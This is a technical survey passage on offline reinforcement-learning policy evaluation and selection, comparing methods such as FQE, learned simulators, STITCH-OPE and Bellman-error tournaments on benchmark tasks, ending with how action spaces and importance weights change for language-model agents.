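The half with good coverage uses logs from the RL Unplugged collection. Its candidates are snapshots from four offline algorithms, including the three that Paine and colleagues used. The table gives the rank correlations of four of the eight methods. The "distributional" version of FQE is Paine and colleagues' program, which predicts a probability distribution over future reward, while the "squared-error" version predicts only the average. The simulator is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the parts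 of the next state one at a time, each given the ones before.

| Task | Weighted IS | FQE, distributional | FQE, squared-error | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | −0.23 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah, run | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Finger, turn | −0.45 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Fish, swim | −0.17 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.91 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
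| Walker, stand | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Walker, walk | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Manipulator, insert ball | −0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.33 |
| Manipulator, insert peg | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.48 | 0.47 |
| Median | −0.17 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

By the medians, the simulator is best, FQE is second and importance sampling (IS) is useless, but the results on some tasks were very different. On the humanoid task, IS had the highest correlation of all eight methods, while squared-error FQE did no better than a random order. On the ball-insertion task, the simulator ranked policies in roughly reverse order, and on peg insertion six of the eight methods had negative correlations. An analyst with a new task can't tell from the medians whether it will be one of these exceptions.

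Methods that estimate occupancy ratios did as badly as importance sampling, with median correlations of −0.11 for DICE and 0.01 for the related variational power method. Although Fu and colleagues had tuned the variational power method on the Cartpole task using true values, its correlation there was also 0.01. In their experience, all the methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the candidate, as it often is in studies that introduce a new estimator. A log of an agent's whole training history instead contains data from many different policies.

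The other half of DOPE takes its logs from a collection called D4RL. The candidates are mostly snapshots of separately trained agents, usually 11 per task. For some robot-hand tasks, the log is a set of human demonstrations with at most about ten thousand transitions. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the first half and 0.25 for this one. The 0.69 is close to the learned simulator's average over the nine tasks. The average over all eight methods in the first half is only about 0.34, so a typical method ranked policies poorly even when coverage was good.

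The order of the methods also changed in the D4RL half. Squared-error FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates had higher rank correlations. On the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal, importance sampling was the only method whose correlation stayed above zero.

The D4RL half includes several logs for many of its tasks, recorded by agents ranging from random to expert. For the same task and candidates, regret@1 varied greatly between logs, and no method was reliable on every log.

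### Two Atari games

Policies that stay close to the data can still be ranked poorly. Liu and colleagues tested selection on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, using recordings of an agent as it learned to play. They sampled a million transitions from different stages of its training, trained policies on half of them with conservative Q-learning, and used the other half to choose among the policies. Conservative Q-learning penalizes the values of actions outside the data, so its policies should resemble those that Paine and colleagues found easy to rank. The candidates varied in the strength of this penalty, with three settings, and in length of training, with twenty settings, which the researchers divided into early and late sets.

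FQE's scores were barely related to true performance in either game. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with five different samples of the recordings, and FQE's choice was sometimes better than a random pick and sometimes worse. Their own method, which picks the candidate whose Q-function has the smallest estimated Bellman error, was no more consistent. Among the early Breakout policies, it tended to pick those with the least training. A Q-function that has barely begun to learn has small values everywhere, so its Bellman errors are small. The method did better on the late set, which was more likely to contain a Q-function close to the correct one.

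The same researchers found that FQE could work very well on two much simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Its regret was small when it used a log of about a thousand episodes that covered all 90 candidates. However, they had produced that log by running a mixture of the candidates, which an operator hopes to avoid, so the result is closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect.

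FQE did less well in a version of Cartpole with random repeated actions when the log also contained episodes from a near-optimal policy, usually because it greatly overrated a single candidate. One such error can spoil the top pick, but it takes up only one place on a shortlist. Liu and colleagues therefore used FQE to choose ten candidates and the Bellman error to choose among them, which was more dependable than using either score alone. They did not report results for this combination on the Atari games, where FQE's whole ranking was poor.

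### Generating episodes with a diffusion model

More recent work has tried to improve the learned simulator. These simulators usually predict one step at a time and feed each prediction into the next, so small errors can grow over hundreds of steps. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) instead generates several steps at once with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, as image generators do.

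1. Cut the logged episodes into short fragments and train the diffusion model to produce realistic fragments that begin in a given state.
2. To evaluate a candidate, start from an initial state and generate a fragment. As the noise comes off, adjust the fragment towards actions that the candidate is likely to take and, less strongly, away from those that the behaviour policy is likely to take.
3. Use the fragment's last state as the start of the next one, and continue until the episode is complete.
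4. Predict the reward at each step with a separate network, and average the total over many generated episodes.

The second step pushes away from the behaviour policy because the model learned from that policy's episodes and would otherwise keep producing similar ones, even when the candidate would act differently. If the push is too strong, however, the fragments become physically impossible.

Fragments of eight steps worked best, so an episode of 768 steps needs 96 fragments instead of 768 separate predictions. Goli and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the squared error. This limit includes the largest ratio of action probabilities raised to the power of the fragment length, whereas importance sampling would raise it to the power of the episode length. If that ratio is 1.5, the factor is about 26 for eight steps and about 1.7 × 10^135 for 768 steps.

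The experiments tested the method on three walking robots from D4RL, using logs from a moderately skilled agent, and on two simpler tasks. Each task had ten candidate policies, trained to different levels of ability. The table gives rank correlation first, then normalised regret@1.

| Task | FQE | One-step simulator | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17, 0.34 | 0.52, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.11 |
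| Walker2d | 0.41, 0.23 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.63, under 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.03, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.08 |
| Pendulum | 0.89, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.07 | 0.96, under 0.01 |
| Acrobot | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.01 |

STITCH-OPE has an average correlation of 0.81 and an average regret of 0.04 across the five tasks, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 for FQE. This is a large improvement on tasks where DOPE's methods had trouble. On Hopper, STITCH-OPE gives the best overall ranking of the ten policies, but using the one-step simulator leads to a better choice of policy.

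Goli and colleagues then kept the three D4RL logs and replaced the candidates with diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise and are now common in robotics. STITCH-OPE's regret was 0.03 or less on all three tasks, although its correlation on Walker2d fell to 0.46. FQE's results changed much more. On HalfCheetah, its correlation rose from −0.03 to 0.59 and its regret fell from 0.36 to under 0.01, but on Walker2d its correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

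Those swings suggest that tests with only ten candidates provide limited evidence. If ten policies are ordered at random, the correlation with their true ranking has a standard deviation of 0.33, whereas the error margins that Goli and colleagues report are mostly below 0.1. The margins come from five repetitions with the same ten candidates, so they leave out variation due to the choice of candidates. STITCH-OPE's advantage is more convincing because it appears on several tasks and with both kinds of candidate. It is unknown whether the advantage would hold outside robotics, as the method's developers acknowledge.

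A smaller experiment also suggests that better models of the future give better rankings. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) scores policies in a simple demonstration environment by predicting where they will go. With an explicit generative model of those predictions, the scores from its two variants had average correlations of 0.88 and 0.99 with true performance, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 without one. For ordinary reward, the generative model made little difference in one variant (1.00 against 0.98). It made far more difference for objectives such as exploring as widely as possible, where both variants had correlations near zero without it.

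### Bus policies ranked by their critics

Shen and colleagues used a much simpler method. They ranked bus-holding policies by the critic's average value at the end of training, and the rank correlation was 0.67. Paine and colleagues' results would suggest that this method should work poorly here, because the bus algorithm, like D4PG, trains its policy to maximise the critic with no term that keeps the policy near the logged data.

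The critics' scores were also mostly too low. If the bad spacing in the log caused this, as Shen and colleagues think, the error would affect all the candidates similarly and have little effect on their ranking.

The task probably explains much of the difference. An action is a single number between zero and the longest permitted hold, so a policy has little room to find untested actions with inflated values. The relabelled holds also come from random variations in traffic, which makes them fairly independent of the state and spreads them across many situations. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future rewards together carry the weight of about ten undiscounted ones, compared with 200 at the 0.995 that Fu and colleagues used, so errors build up over fewer steps. The humanoid tasks, by contrast, had 56 degrees of freedom and used camera images instead of a short list of distances.

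This explanation comes from comparing the two studies. Shen and colleagues tried only one route and did not compare the critic with FQE or another score. Their p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which implies 50 to 60 candidates, shows that the correlation was not due to chance. But the gap between the two groups of policies could produce such a value by itself, and they report no separate correlation for the useful group, whose returns lay mostly between −0.25 and −0.18.

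### Learning the ranking directly

All of these methods estimate the policies' values and then sort them. An alternative, which Jin and colleagues call supervised off-policy ranking, is to train a program on policies whose order is already known and have it rank new ones. They argue that a company with a recommender system has usually deployed many policies over the years and knows how well each one did, but that ordinary off-policy evaluation doesn't use those results.

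Their program represents a policy by what it would do in a sample of logged states. It groups similar states into clusters, summarises the policy's actions within each cluster, combines the summaries and produces a score f. Training adjusts the program so that better policies get higher scores. For two policies i and j, it treats

1 / (1 + exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)))

as the probability that i is better, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct order. If i scores 2 more than j, that probability is 0.88. The penalty is then 0.13 if i really is better and 2.13 if it is worse. Only the order of the training policies matters, so their exact values are not needed.

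The program does not use the logged rewards. Jin and colleagues reason that the reward for an action missing from the log is unknown, while the record of a deployed policy is direct evidence of how good it is. The drawback is that the program can learn about good behaviour only from the policies with known results.

Obtaining those results requires many live episodes. For each of three walking robots, the researchers saved 50 snapshots of an agent as it learned and ran each one for 100 episodes. They trained the program on 30 of the snapshots, used ten to tune it and kept ten for testing. The labels for training and tuning therefore required 4,000 episodes per robot, while running the ten test snapshots directly would have required only 1,000. The approach makes sense when the labels already exist, or when the same program will rank many future batches of candidates.

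Jin and colleagues report that their method achieved better rank correlation and regret than FQE, a learned simulator, weighted importance sampling and DualDICE. None of those methods had the labels, so the comparison shows that past results are useful but is weaker evidence about which method uses a log best. The remaining ten snapshots are also an easy test, because they come from the same training run as the labelled ones. A second test set, with policies from three offline algorithms, more closely resembles the situation of an operator who has changed training methods since the last deployment.

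In *PoRank*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues compare policies in pairs. Their program receives both policies' actions in the same states and predicts which policy is better. A policy's final score is its average predicted chance of beating the others. Two good policies may differ only at a few critical moments, which are easier to find by comparing the policies side by side than by summarizing each one separately.

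PoRank can also learn without live results. Several off-policy estimators each label which of two training policies is better, and PoRank treats these labels like crowdsourced ones that may be wrong. An extra layer, used only in training, learns how reliable each estimator is and corrects for its systematic errors. Gu and colleagues report that PoRank beats existing methods when it has true labels and remains competitive when it has only the estimators' labels.

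The second version can gain more if the estimators make different mistakes. If three estimators each order a pair correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes all three look reliable. Estimators that use the same log can easily share errors, for instance about actions the log does not contain. True labels can correct these shared errors, but adding similar estimators cannot.

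### Why the results differ

The differences between these studies have at least four possible sources, and the experiments test some of them much better than others.

The evidence on coverage is strong. When Fu and colleagues changed the log but kept the same candidates, the quality of the choice changed a great deal. The fall from 0.69 to 0.25 between the halves of DOPE shows how much worse results can get under realistic conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the tasks, the number of candidates and the way they were trained also changed.

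The best evidence that the candidates' origin matters is the contrast between D4PG and the two imitating algorithms, since Paine and colleagues held the log and the critic's training fixed. The Atari result shows that a conservative algorithm isn't enough by itself, but the reason for the failure is unclear. FQE had only half a million transitions to learn from, and it ran on different software, with different candidates, from the FQE that did well in 2020. Liu and colleagues suspect poor coverage, because nobody had explored the games with these candidates in mind, but they did not vary coverage in the Atari experiment.

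No study deliberately varied the spread of true values, although it must affect the correlations. If a score's errors are independent of the true values, the ordinary correlation between the two is

s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. With errors of 10, the correlation is 0.89 if the true values have a standard deviation of 20, and 0.45 if it is 5. The score is equally accurate in both cases. Snapshots that run from random to expert, as in much of DOPE, are therefore a gentler test than the output of a sensible hyperparameter search. The Atari policies came from a single algorithm with a fairly narrow grid, which may be part of the reason that FQE could not order them.

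The last source is FQE itself. In DOPE, two versions of FQE used the same log and the same candidates, but their correlations on the humanoid task were 0.74 and −0.02. The distributional critic in one of them may not explain the gap, since Paine and colleagues got similar estimates with and without one in their own software. The cause may instead be less visible choices, such as the network's architecture or the optimiser. Paine and colleagues also found that the number of training steps mattered little, except in a D4PG case on Cartpole that eventually diverged.

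A new method's advantage over FQE therefore depends partly on which version of FQE its developers ran. An operator faces the same uncertainty with more at stake, because choosing the better version by its results requires the true values that FQE is supposed to estimate. Paine and colleagues used the default settings of an existing program for every task. Liu and colleagues likewise fixed the network in advance, because they knew of no clear way to choose it from the logged data.

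## Experiments on choosing the evaluator itself

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can help an analyst choose a policy's training settings, but it has settings of its own, such as network size, learning rate and number of training rounds. Learned simulators require similar choices. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ask who tunes the hyperparameters of the methods used to tune offline training.

These settings can change which policy ranks first, which may be why two versions of FQE disagreed sharply on the humanoid task. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) found that the quality of the policies FQE selected on three simulated robots depended on its settings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found in preliminary work that FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, leaving no usable score. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues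 add that the MAGIC estimator and importance sampling with capped weights are also sensitive to their settings.

Held-out transitions contain no true Q-values to compare the results of different settings with, so the closest thing to an ordinary validation error is the temporal-difference (TD) error.

### Why squared TD error misleads

Take one state-action pair. Let Y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) be the target from one logged transition, and let m be the average of Y over all the next states that could have followed. The Bellman error at that pair is Q − m, which is zero everywhere for the correct Q-function. The log shows Y but not m, and

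E[(Q − Y)²] = (Q − m)² + Var(Y)

The first term is the squared Bellman error. The second is variance from noise in the environment, but its size depends on the candidate, because Y includes the candidate's values for the next states. A Q-function that gives every next state nearly the same value has a small variance term, even if those values are wrong.

Suppose a policy's first action earns nothing and leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The policy then earns 10 in the good state or nothing in the bad one, and the episode ends. Without discounting, its true value is 5. The table compares the correct Q-function with one that is too flat, with errors averaged over all logged transitions.

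| Q-function | Start | Good state | Bad state | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Too flat | 7 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Choosing by squared TD error selects the flat function, which scores the policy at 7 when its true value is 5. If another policy reliably earns 6 and is scored correctly, the analyst will deploy the worse policy. A larger log would not help, because the variance term does not shrink with more data.

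Two next states sampled independently from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the analyst could multiply their two TD errors instead of squaring one. For the correct function, the product at the start is 25 half the time and −25 half the time, so it averages zero. But a log rarely contains the same state and action twice. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. It disappears in a deterministic environment, where the variance term is zero.

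### Two different uses of Bellman error

One use is to choose the best Q-function for accurately estimating a single policy's value. The target contains that policy's next action. To choose among policies, the analyst repeats the procedure for each one and compares the estimates.

The other use of the Bellman error is to choose among policies directly. Each candidate Q-function defines a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The target contains the highest next value, max Q(s′, a′), instead of the value of a given policy's action, so the correct function is the optimal Q-function, whose policy is the best possible. The analyst deploys the policy whose Q-function has the smallest Bellman error, hoping that the function is close to optimal.

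Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give a counterexample to this second use. Multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 leaves its policy unchanged, since the best action still has the highest value, but greatly increases its Bellman error. In the earlier one-step task, where L earns 1 and R earns 2, the multiplied function gives values of 100 and 200. If L makes up 90 per cent of the log, the multiplied function's average squared Bellman error is about 12,700. A noisy function that gives 1.6 and 1.5 has an error of 0.35, but its policy chooses L. An analyst who selects by Bellman error will choose the noisy function however large the log is, unless the candidates also include one close to the optimal Q-function.

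The opposite mistake, choosing a bad policy, is possible when an algorithm trains its policy and critic separately, because an accurate critic has no Bellman error even if the policy is bad. Zhang and Jiang therefore subtract a multiple of the average Q-value from the error, so that high-value policies get better scores. The multiple is another setting, and they tuned it on one of their robots.

### Estimating the Bellman error by regression

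If the log does not show m, a regression can estimate it. Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), which Zitovsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a network for each candidate to predict the target Y from the state and action. This prediction approximates m, and the candidate's score is the average squared difference between the prediction and Q.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues changed what the network predicts. Their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), works as follows for choosing among policies:

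1. For each candidate Q-function, compute δ = r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) on every logged transition.
2. Train several networks of different sizes to predict δ from the state and action.
3. Keep the network g that predicts δ best on held-out transitions.
4. Score the candidate by the average of 2gδ − g², and choose the lowest score.

If g is the true average of δ at each state and action, then the average of 2gδ is 2g², and the score is the squared Bellman error without the variance term. For the correct function in the table above, δ at the start is 5 or −5 with equal probability, so the best prediction of δ is zero and the score is also zero.

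The third step is valid here because δ is a fixed number for each transition once the candidate is given, so choosing a network is an ordinary supervised problem. In FQE, however, the targets contain the function being fitted, so a smaller held-out error need not mean a better Q-function. Predicting δ should also take less data than predicting Y. If a candidate is nearly correct, its Bellman error is close to zero everywhere and a small network can represent it, while Y is about as complicated as the Q-function.

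Experiments on Cartpole and Acrobot, with and without random repeated actions, support both design choices. With enough data, all the methods based on Bellman error reached the same regret, but IBES needed fewer episodes than SBV or a version of IBES that predicts the target. IBES chose among networks with 32 to 256 hidden units. Fixing the size at 32 gave poor choices in the tasks with random repeated actions, even with a large dataset, and fixing it at 256 worked only with plenty of data.

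The guarantee for IBES is weaker than the one for FQE. It requires the log to cover an optimal policy as well as every candidate, and it limits the loss in true value to

2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

where H is the number of decisions, C is the coverage ratio, ε_est is the error in estimating the Bellman errors, and ε_sub is the smallest squared Bellman error among the candidates. Only ε_est shrinks with more data. With 20 decisions, a coverage ratio of 10 and an ε_sub of 0.01, the permitted loss stays at 12.6 however large the log. If each reward is at most 1, the best possible total is 20.

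How IBES compared with FQE depended on the log. FQE did well on Cartpole and Acrobot with a log that covered all the candidates. When the log also included episodes from a near-optimal policy, IBES did better, especially on Cartpole, as its extra coverage condition would suggest. IBES also often did better with few episodes.

Using FQE to shortlist policies and IBES to choose among them, as described earlier, probably worked well because the two methods fail differently. FQE tended to overrate a single policy, while IBES sometimes chose a Q-function with a small Bellman error whose policy was not the best. The combination selects a policy only if FQE rates it highly enough to make the shortlist and its Q-function has the smallest Bellman error there. However, the analyst still has to choose FQE's network and the length of the shortlist, and neither method alone reliably beat random selection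 on the Atari games.

### Grouping states by their predicted values

BVFT, the batch value-function tournament, avoids regression networks altogether. Xie and Jiang proposed it as a theoretical method, and Zhang and Jiang made it practical. To score a candidate Qᵢ against another candidate Qⱼ:

1. Round the values of both functions to some resolution.
2. Put logged state-action pairs in the same group if Qᵢ gives them all the same rounded value and Qⱼ does too.
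3. Average Qᵢ's targets within each group.
4. Measure how far Qᵢ is from these group averages.

The candidate's score is its largest error against any Qⱼ, and the candidate with the lowest score is selected. If either function in a pair is correct, every state and action in a group has the same correct value, apart from rounding, so averaging over the group removes noise without averaging away real differences. In the two-outcome example, the start, the good state and the bad state form three groups. The correct function's targets at the start average 5, which is its value there, so its error is zero. The flat function is still off by 2 in the good state and 6 in the bad one.

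The resolution is hard to choose. Coarse rounding distorts the values. If the rounding is so fine that every logged transition has its own group, nothing is averaged and BVFT becomes squared TD error again. Zhang and Jiang reasoned that as the groups grow, the loss should first fall, because averaging removes the variance term, and then rise as rounding errors dominate. They therefore tried many resolutions and chose the one with the smallest loss. This did almost as well as the best fixed resolution chosen with hindsight.

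Using 50,000 transitions, BVFT almost always ranked policies better than squared TD error did on five Atari games and four simpler control tasks. On the Atari games, it performed about as well as FQE did with a million transitions. That comparison is rough because Zhang and Jiang had no offline way to tune FQE and used the network that had trained the best policy in one of the games.

Later studies found a much smaller advantage for BVFT. It gave nearly the same results as squared TD error in three of Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues' four tasks, and in most of Liu, Zhao and colleagues' tests on a simulated robot. This is probably because BVFT averaged too few transitions in each group. If each function can take 100 values, there can be up to 10,000 groups, and the robot tests used only 3,200 transitions.

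The same difficulty appears in the theory. To estimate a policy's value to within ε, BVFT's guarantee requires a number of transitions proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as much data. Roughly, this is because there are up to 1/ε² groups, and each group's average needs about 1/ε² transitions. The guarantee also assumes that a candidate is close to the correct Q-function and that the log has broader coverage than IBES requires.

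### Multiplying TD errors instead of squaring them

Squaring causes the bias, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid it. Their LSTD-Tournament (the initials stand for least-squares temporal difference) chooses among Q-functions for a single policy, and its loss is

loss(Qᵢ) = maxₖ |average of Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))]|

The term in square brackets is Qᵢ's TD error. For the correct function, the TD error averages zero at every state and action, so it also averages zero after multiplication by any function of the state and action. For a wrong function, some multipliers should give a nonzero average, and the method uses the candidates themselves as multipliers. In the two-outcome example, the correct function has a loss of 0. The flat function's TD errors average 0 at the start, −2 in the good state and 6 in the bad one. Multiplying these errors by the correct function's values and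 averaging over all transitions gives −5, and using the flat function's own values gives 5, so the flat function's loss is 5.

This approach removes the need for groups or regressions. Its guarantee requires data proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The guarantee assumes that the correct Q-function is among the candidates and that a matrix computed for each pair of candidates is safely invertible. The second assumption fails when two candidates are nearly proportional to each other, which can easily happen with two FQE runs that use similar settings.

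Even with the better rate, the guarantee is uninformative at realistic dataset sizes. With values between 0 and 1, 15 candidates and a smallest singular value of 0.1 for those matrices, 3,200 transitions give an error limit of about 12 at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 45 million transitions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well the method works.

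Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoided training candidate Q-functions because the quality of trained ones is hard to control. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and made 15 versions with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of random force. One version served as the real world and produced the log. The candidates were a given policy's Q-functions in all 15 versions of that set, including the real one. Since the selectors use a Q-function's values only at logged points, the researchers could estimate each value by running the policy 128 times from that point in the corresponding version. They repeated this for ten policies and measured the error in estimated value.

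LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Some others beat it in particular versions of Hopper but failed badly in different ones. For example, choosing the simulator whose predicted next states were closest to the logged ones worked poorly when there was a lot of random force. The researchers had expected selectors with access to the candidate simulators to beat LSTD-Tournament, but these selectors generally did not in a smaller test with five candidates.

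When the log came from a policy very different from those being evaluated, no method did well everywhere, and LSTD-Tournament was worse than random choice in one environment. Every method's errors also grew when the researchers removed the real version from the candidates and left only increasingly different ones. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because any choice gives a good estimate when they are nearly the same, and the wrong ones are easy to detect when they are very different.

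### Pairwise Bellman validation

With an unlucky choice of multiplier, a function's errors can cancel and go undetected. The flat function's errors are −2 in the good state and 6 in the bad one, so a multiplier of 6 in the good state and 2 in the bad one gives products of −12 and 12, which cancel. In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed using the differences between candidates as multipliers. If Qⱼ is correct, then Qᵢ − Qⱼ is exactly Qᵢ's error, so multiplying by it squares the error. For the flat function, the products are 4 and 36, which cannot cancel.

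Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) computes this average product for every pair, subtracts a penalty, and scores each candidate by its worst result. With h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, the penalty is

¼ |average of h(s, a) × [h(s, a) − γh(s′, π(s′))]|

The penalty matters when no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate then has some Bellman error, and without the penalty, comparing it with a very inaccurate candidate would multiply that error by the large difference between them. The product grows in proportion to the difference, but the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so very bad candidates have little influence on the score. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the flat one scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

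Unlike LSTD-Tournament's guarantee, PBV's doesn't need the correct Q-function to be among the candidates and doesn't weaken when two candidates are nearly identical. It does need coercivity, the assumption that the products cannot cancel when averaged over the log. This assumption can fail in the earlier example where FQE diverged, in which state X leads to Y and a wrong Q-function gives them values of w and 2w. The product is −0.8w² in X and 0.4w² in Y. If a third of the logged transitions start in X and the rest in Y, the average is zero, and PBV cannot detect the error however large w is.

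An importance-weighted version avoids this assumption by weighting each transition by how often the policy would visit it. For episodes that start in X, the weights are 10 per cent for X and 90 per cent for Y, which gives an average of 0.28w². But the analyst has to estimate these weights, and van der Laan and colleagues use another tournament to choose among the estimates. They discard estimates that put too much weight on a few transitions, and flatten the chosen weights by an amount that the analyst must set.

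| Method | What it chooses | What the candidates must include | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBV, IBES | a policy | a nearly optimal Q-function | coverage of all candidates and an optimal policy |
| BVFT | a policy, or a Q-function for one policy | a nearly correct Q-function | broader coverage |
| LSTD-Tournament | a Q-function for one policy | the correct Q-function | no two candidates nearly proportional |
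| PBV | a Q-function for one policy | nothing specific | coercivity |
| Importance-weighted PBV | a Q-function for one policy | nothing specific | accurate visiting weights |

### Tests with learned Q-functions

Van der Laan and colleagues compared the selectors on the Hopper candidates from the earlier study and on Q-functions that FQE learned with 60 combinations of network, learning rate and training length. The table gives the average error in estimated value after selection with 3,200 transitions. The Hopper errors are in reward units. The D4RL errors come from 220 combinations of log and policy on four simulated robots, and are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies' values. "Mixed log" means that each logged episode came from one of the ten policies under evaluation, chosen at random.

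| Selector | Hopper, original log | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, mixed log, learned candidates | D4RL, learned candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 16.61 | 0.599 |
| Importance-weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 12.85 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 14.55 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, plain | 2.46 | 6.50 | 16.05 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 99.01 | 0.733 |

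Squared TD error is clearly the worst, as the theory predicts. On the original Hopper candidates, PBV's average error is 1.32 lower than that of normalised LSTD-Tournament, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 3.52. The benefit of importance weighting is uncertain. On the mixed log, the weighted version of PBV has an error 3.77 lower than plain PBV, but the interval includes zero. The best amount of flattening also changed with the size of the log, so an analyst using the weighted version still has to choose a setting that affects the result.

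Errors are several times larger on the mixed log than on the original one, even though the policy under evaluation generated a tenth of the mixed log's episodes. The candidate Q-functions are the most likely cause. Those taken from altered simulators are each correct for some version of the robot, and one is exactly right, whereas those fitted by FQE may all be wrong. The Hopper protocol therefore tests whether a selector can find a good Q-function among the candidates, but not whether an analyst is likely to have one.

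On the D4RL logs, the choice among the tournament methods hardly mattered, since their errors differed by at most 0.012. Those errors averaged about 0.6, whereas always guessing the midpoint between the best and worst policies' values would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Increasing the validation data from 3,200 transitions to 51,200 left PBV's error at 0.60, so a shortage of validation data was not the main problem. Replacing the logs with data from mixtures of the eleven policies under evaluation reduced PBV's error to 0.09, so better coverage improved the estimates far more than a better selector did.

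### Combining several estimators

An analyst can average several evaluators instead of choosing one. OPERA, which Nie, Chandak and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines estimates from different evaluators into one weighted estimate. MAGIC similarly combines estimates within an episode.

As with PoRank's labels, combining estimators helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose two unbiased estimates of a policy's value have independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4. Weighting them by 0.64 and 0.36 gives a standard deviation of 2.4, lower than either estimate alone. To find such weights, the analyst has to know the size of the errors and their correlation. The analyst can resample the log to estimate how much each estimate varies, but cannot detect a bias shared by every resample this way.

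### From better estimates to better choices

A more accurate evaluator can lead to a worse choice of policy. Suppose two policies are worth 10 and 9, and one version of FQE underestimates both by 6. It scores them 4 and 3, which is the right order. A selector that works on each policy separately keeps this version for the first policy but finds an exact Q-function for the second. The scores are now 4 and 9, so the analyst picks the worse policy even though the average error has halved from 6 to 3. Choosing a different evaluator or set of weights for each policy can change the ranking in this way because the policies no longer share the same error.

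Zhang and Jiang ran several versions of FQE on every policy for their three robots, then used a form of BVFT to choose the best Q-function for each policy and ranked the policies by the values those functions gave. They also ranked all the pairs of policies and Q-functions together, using BVFT's error minus a multiple of the average value. Both approaches chose policies about as well as the best version of FQE, which an analyst could not have identified in advance, or better. Choosing a Q-function for each policy separately also gave more accurate value estimates than any single version of FQE.

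The test covered only three tasks, and FQE needed a million transitions for each. When the researchers used only one version of FQE, ranking by its values alone worked as well as adding BVFT, so most of the improvement over the original critics came from FQE. BVFT helped by protecting against choosing a bad version of FQE.

The published evidence on the newer tournaments covers only estimation error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that lower error is the right goal for an evaluator and leave its effect on policy choice to future work. Van der Laan and colleagues also report errors in value, not rankings or regret. Their D4RL experiments already include estimated and true values for eleven policies on each of 20 logs, so rankings and regret could be computed without further training. An average error of 0.6 would matter little for selection if all eleven policies shared most of it, but would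 matter a great deal otherwise.

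## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes. A web agent reads a page, writes a search query or names a link to click, and repeats this with each new page until the task ends. Developers produce many versions of an agent, and testing them all live costs money and can do damage, for instance if an agent places a wrong order.

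### What changes when actions are text

For a language-model agent, an action is a whole response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token responses, so a log will rarely contain the response a candidate policy would write. The state is the whole history of the episode, because the right next step depends on what the agent has seen and tried. Two episodes rarely share a history after the first turn or two, so any scoring method has to generalise from similar texts.

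Importance weights also grow faster, because every token a model writes multiplies the weight by another ratio. If a candidate gives each logged token 5 per cent more probability than the behaviour policy did, the weight over ten turns of 50 tokens is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of such a weight, in units called nats, which here is about 24.

Policies can look similar at each turn and still have extreme importance weights. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that after further training, an agent's individual actions remained plausible under the original model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, against 10.3 for the original model's own actions. But if two models' log-probabilities differ by 2 in the same direction on each of ten turns, the weight is e²⁰, nearly 500 million.

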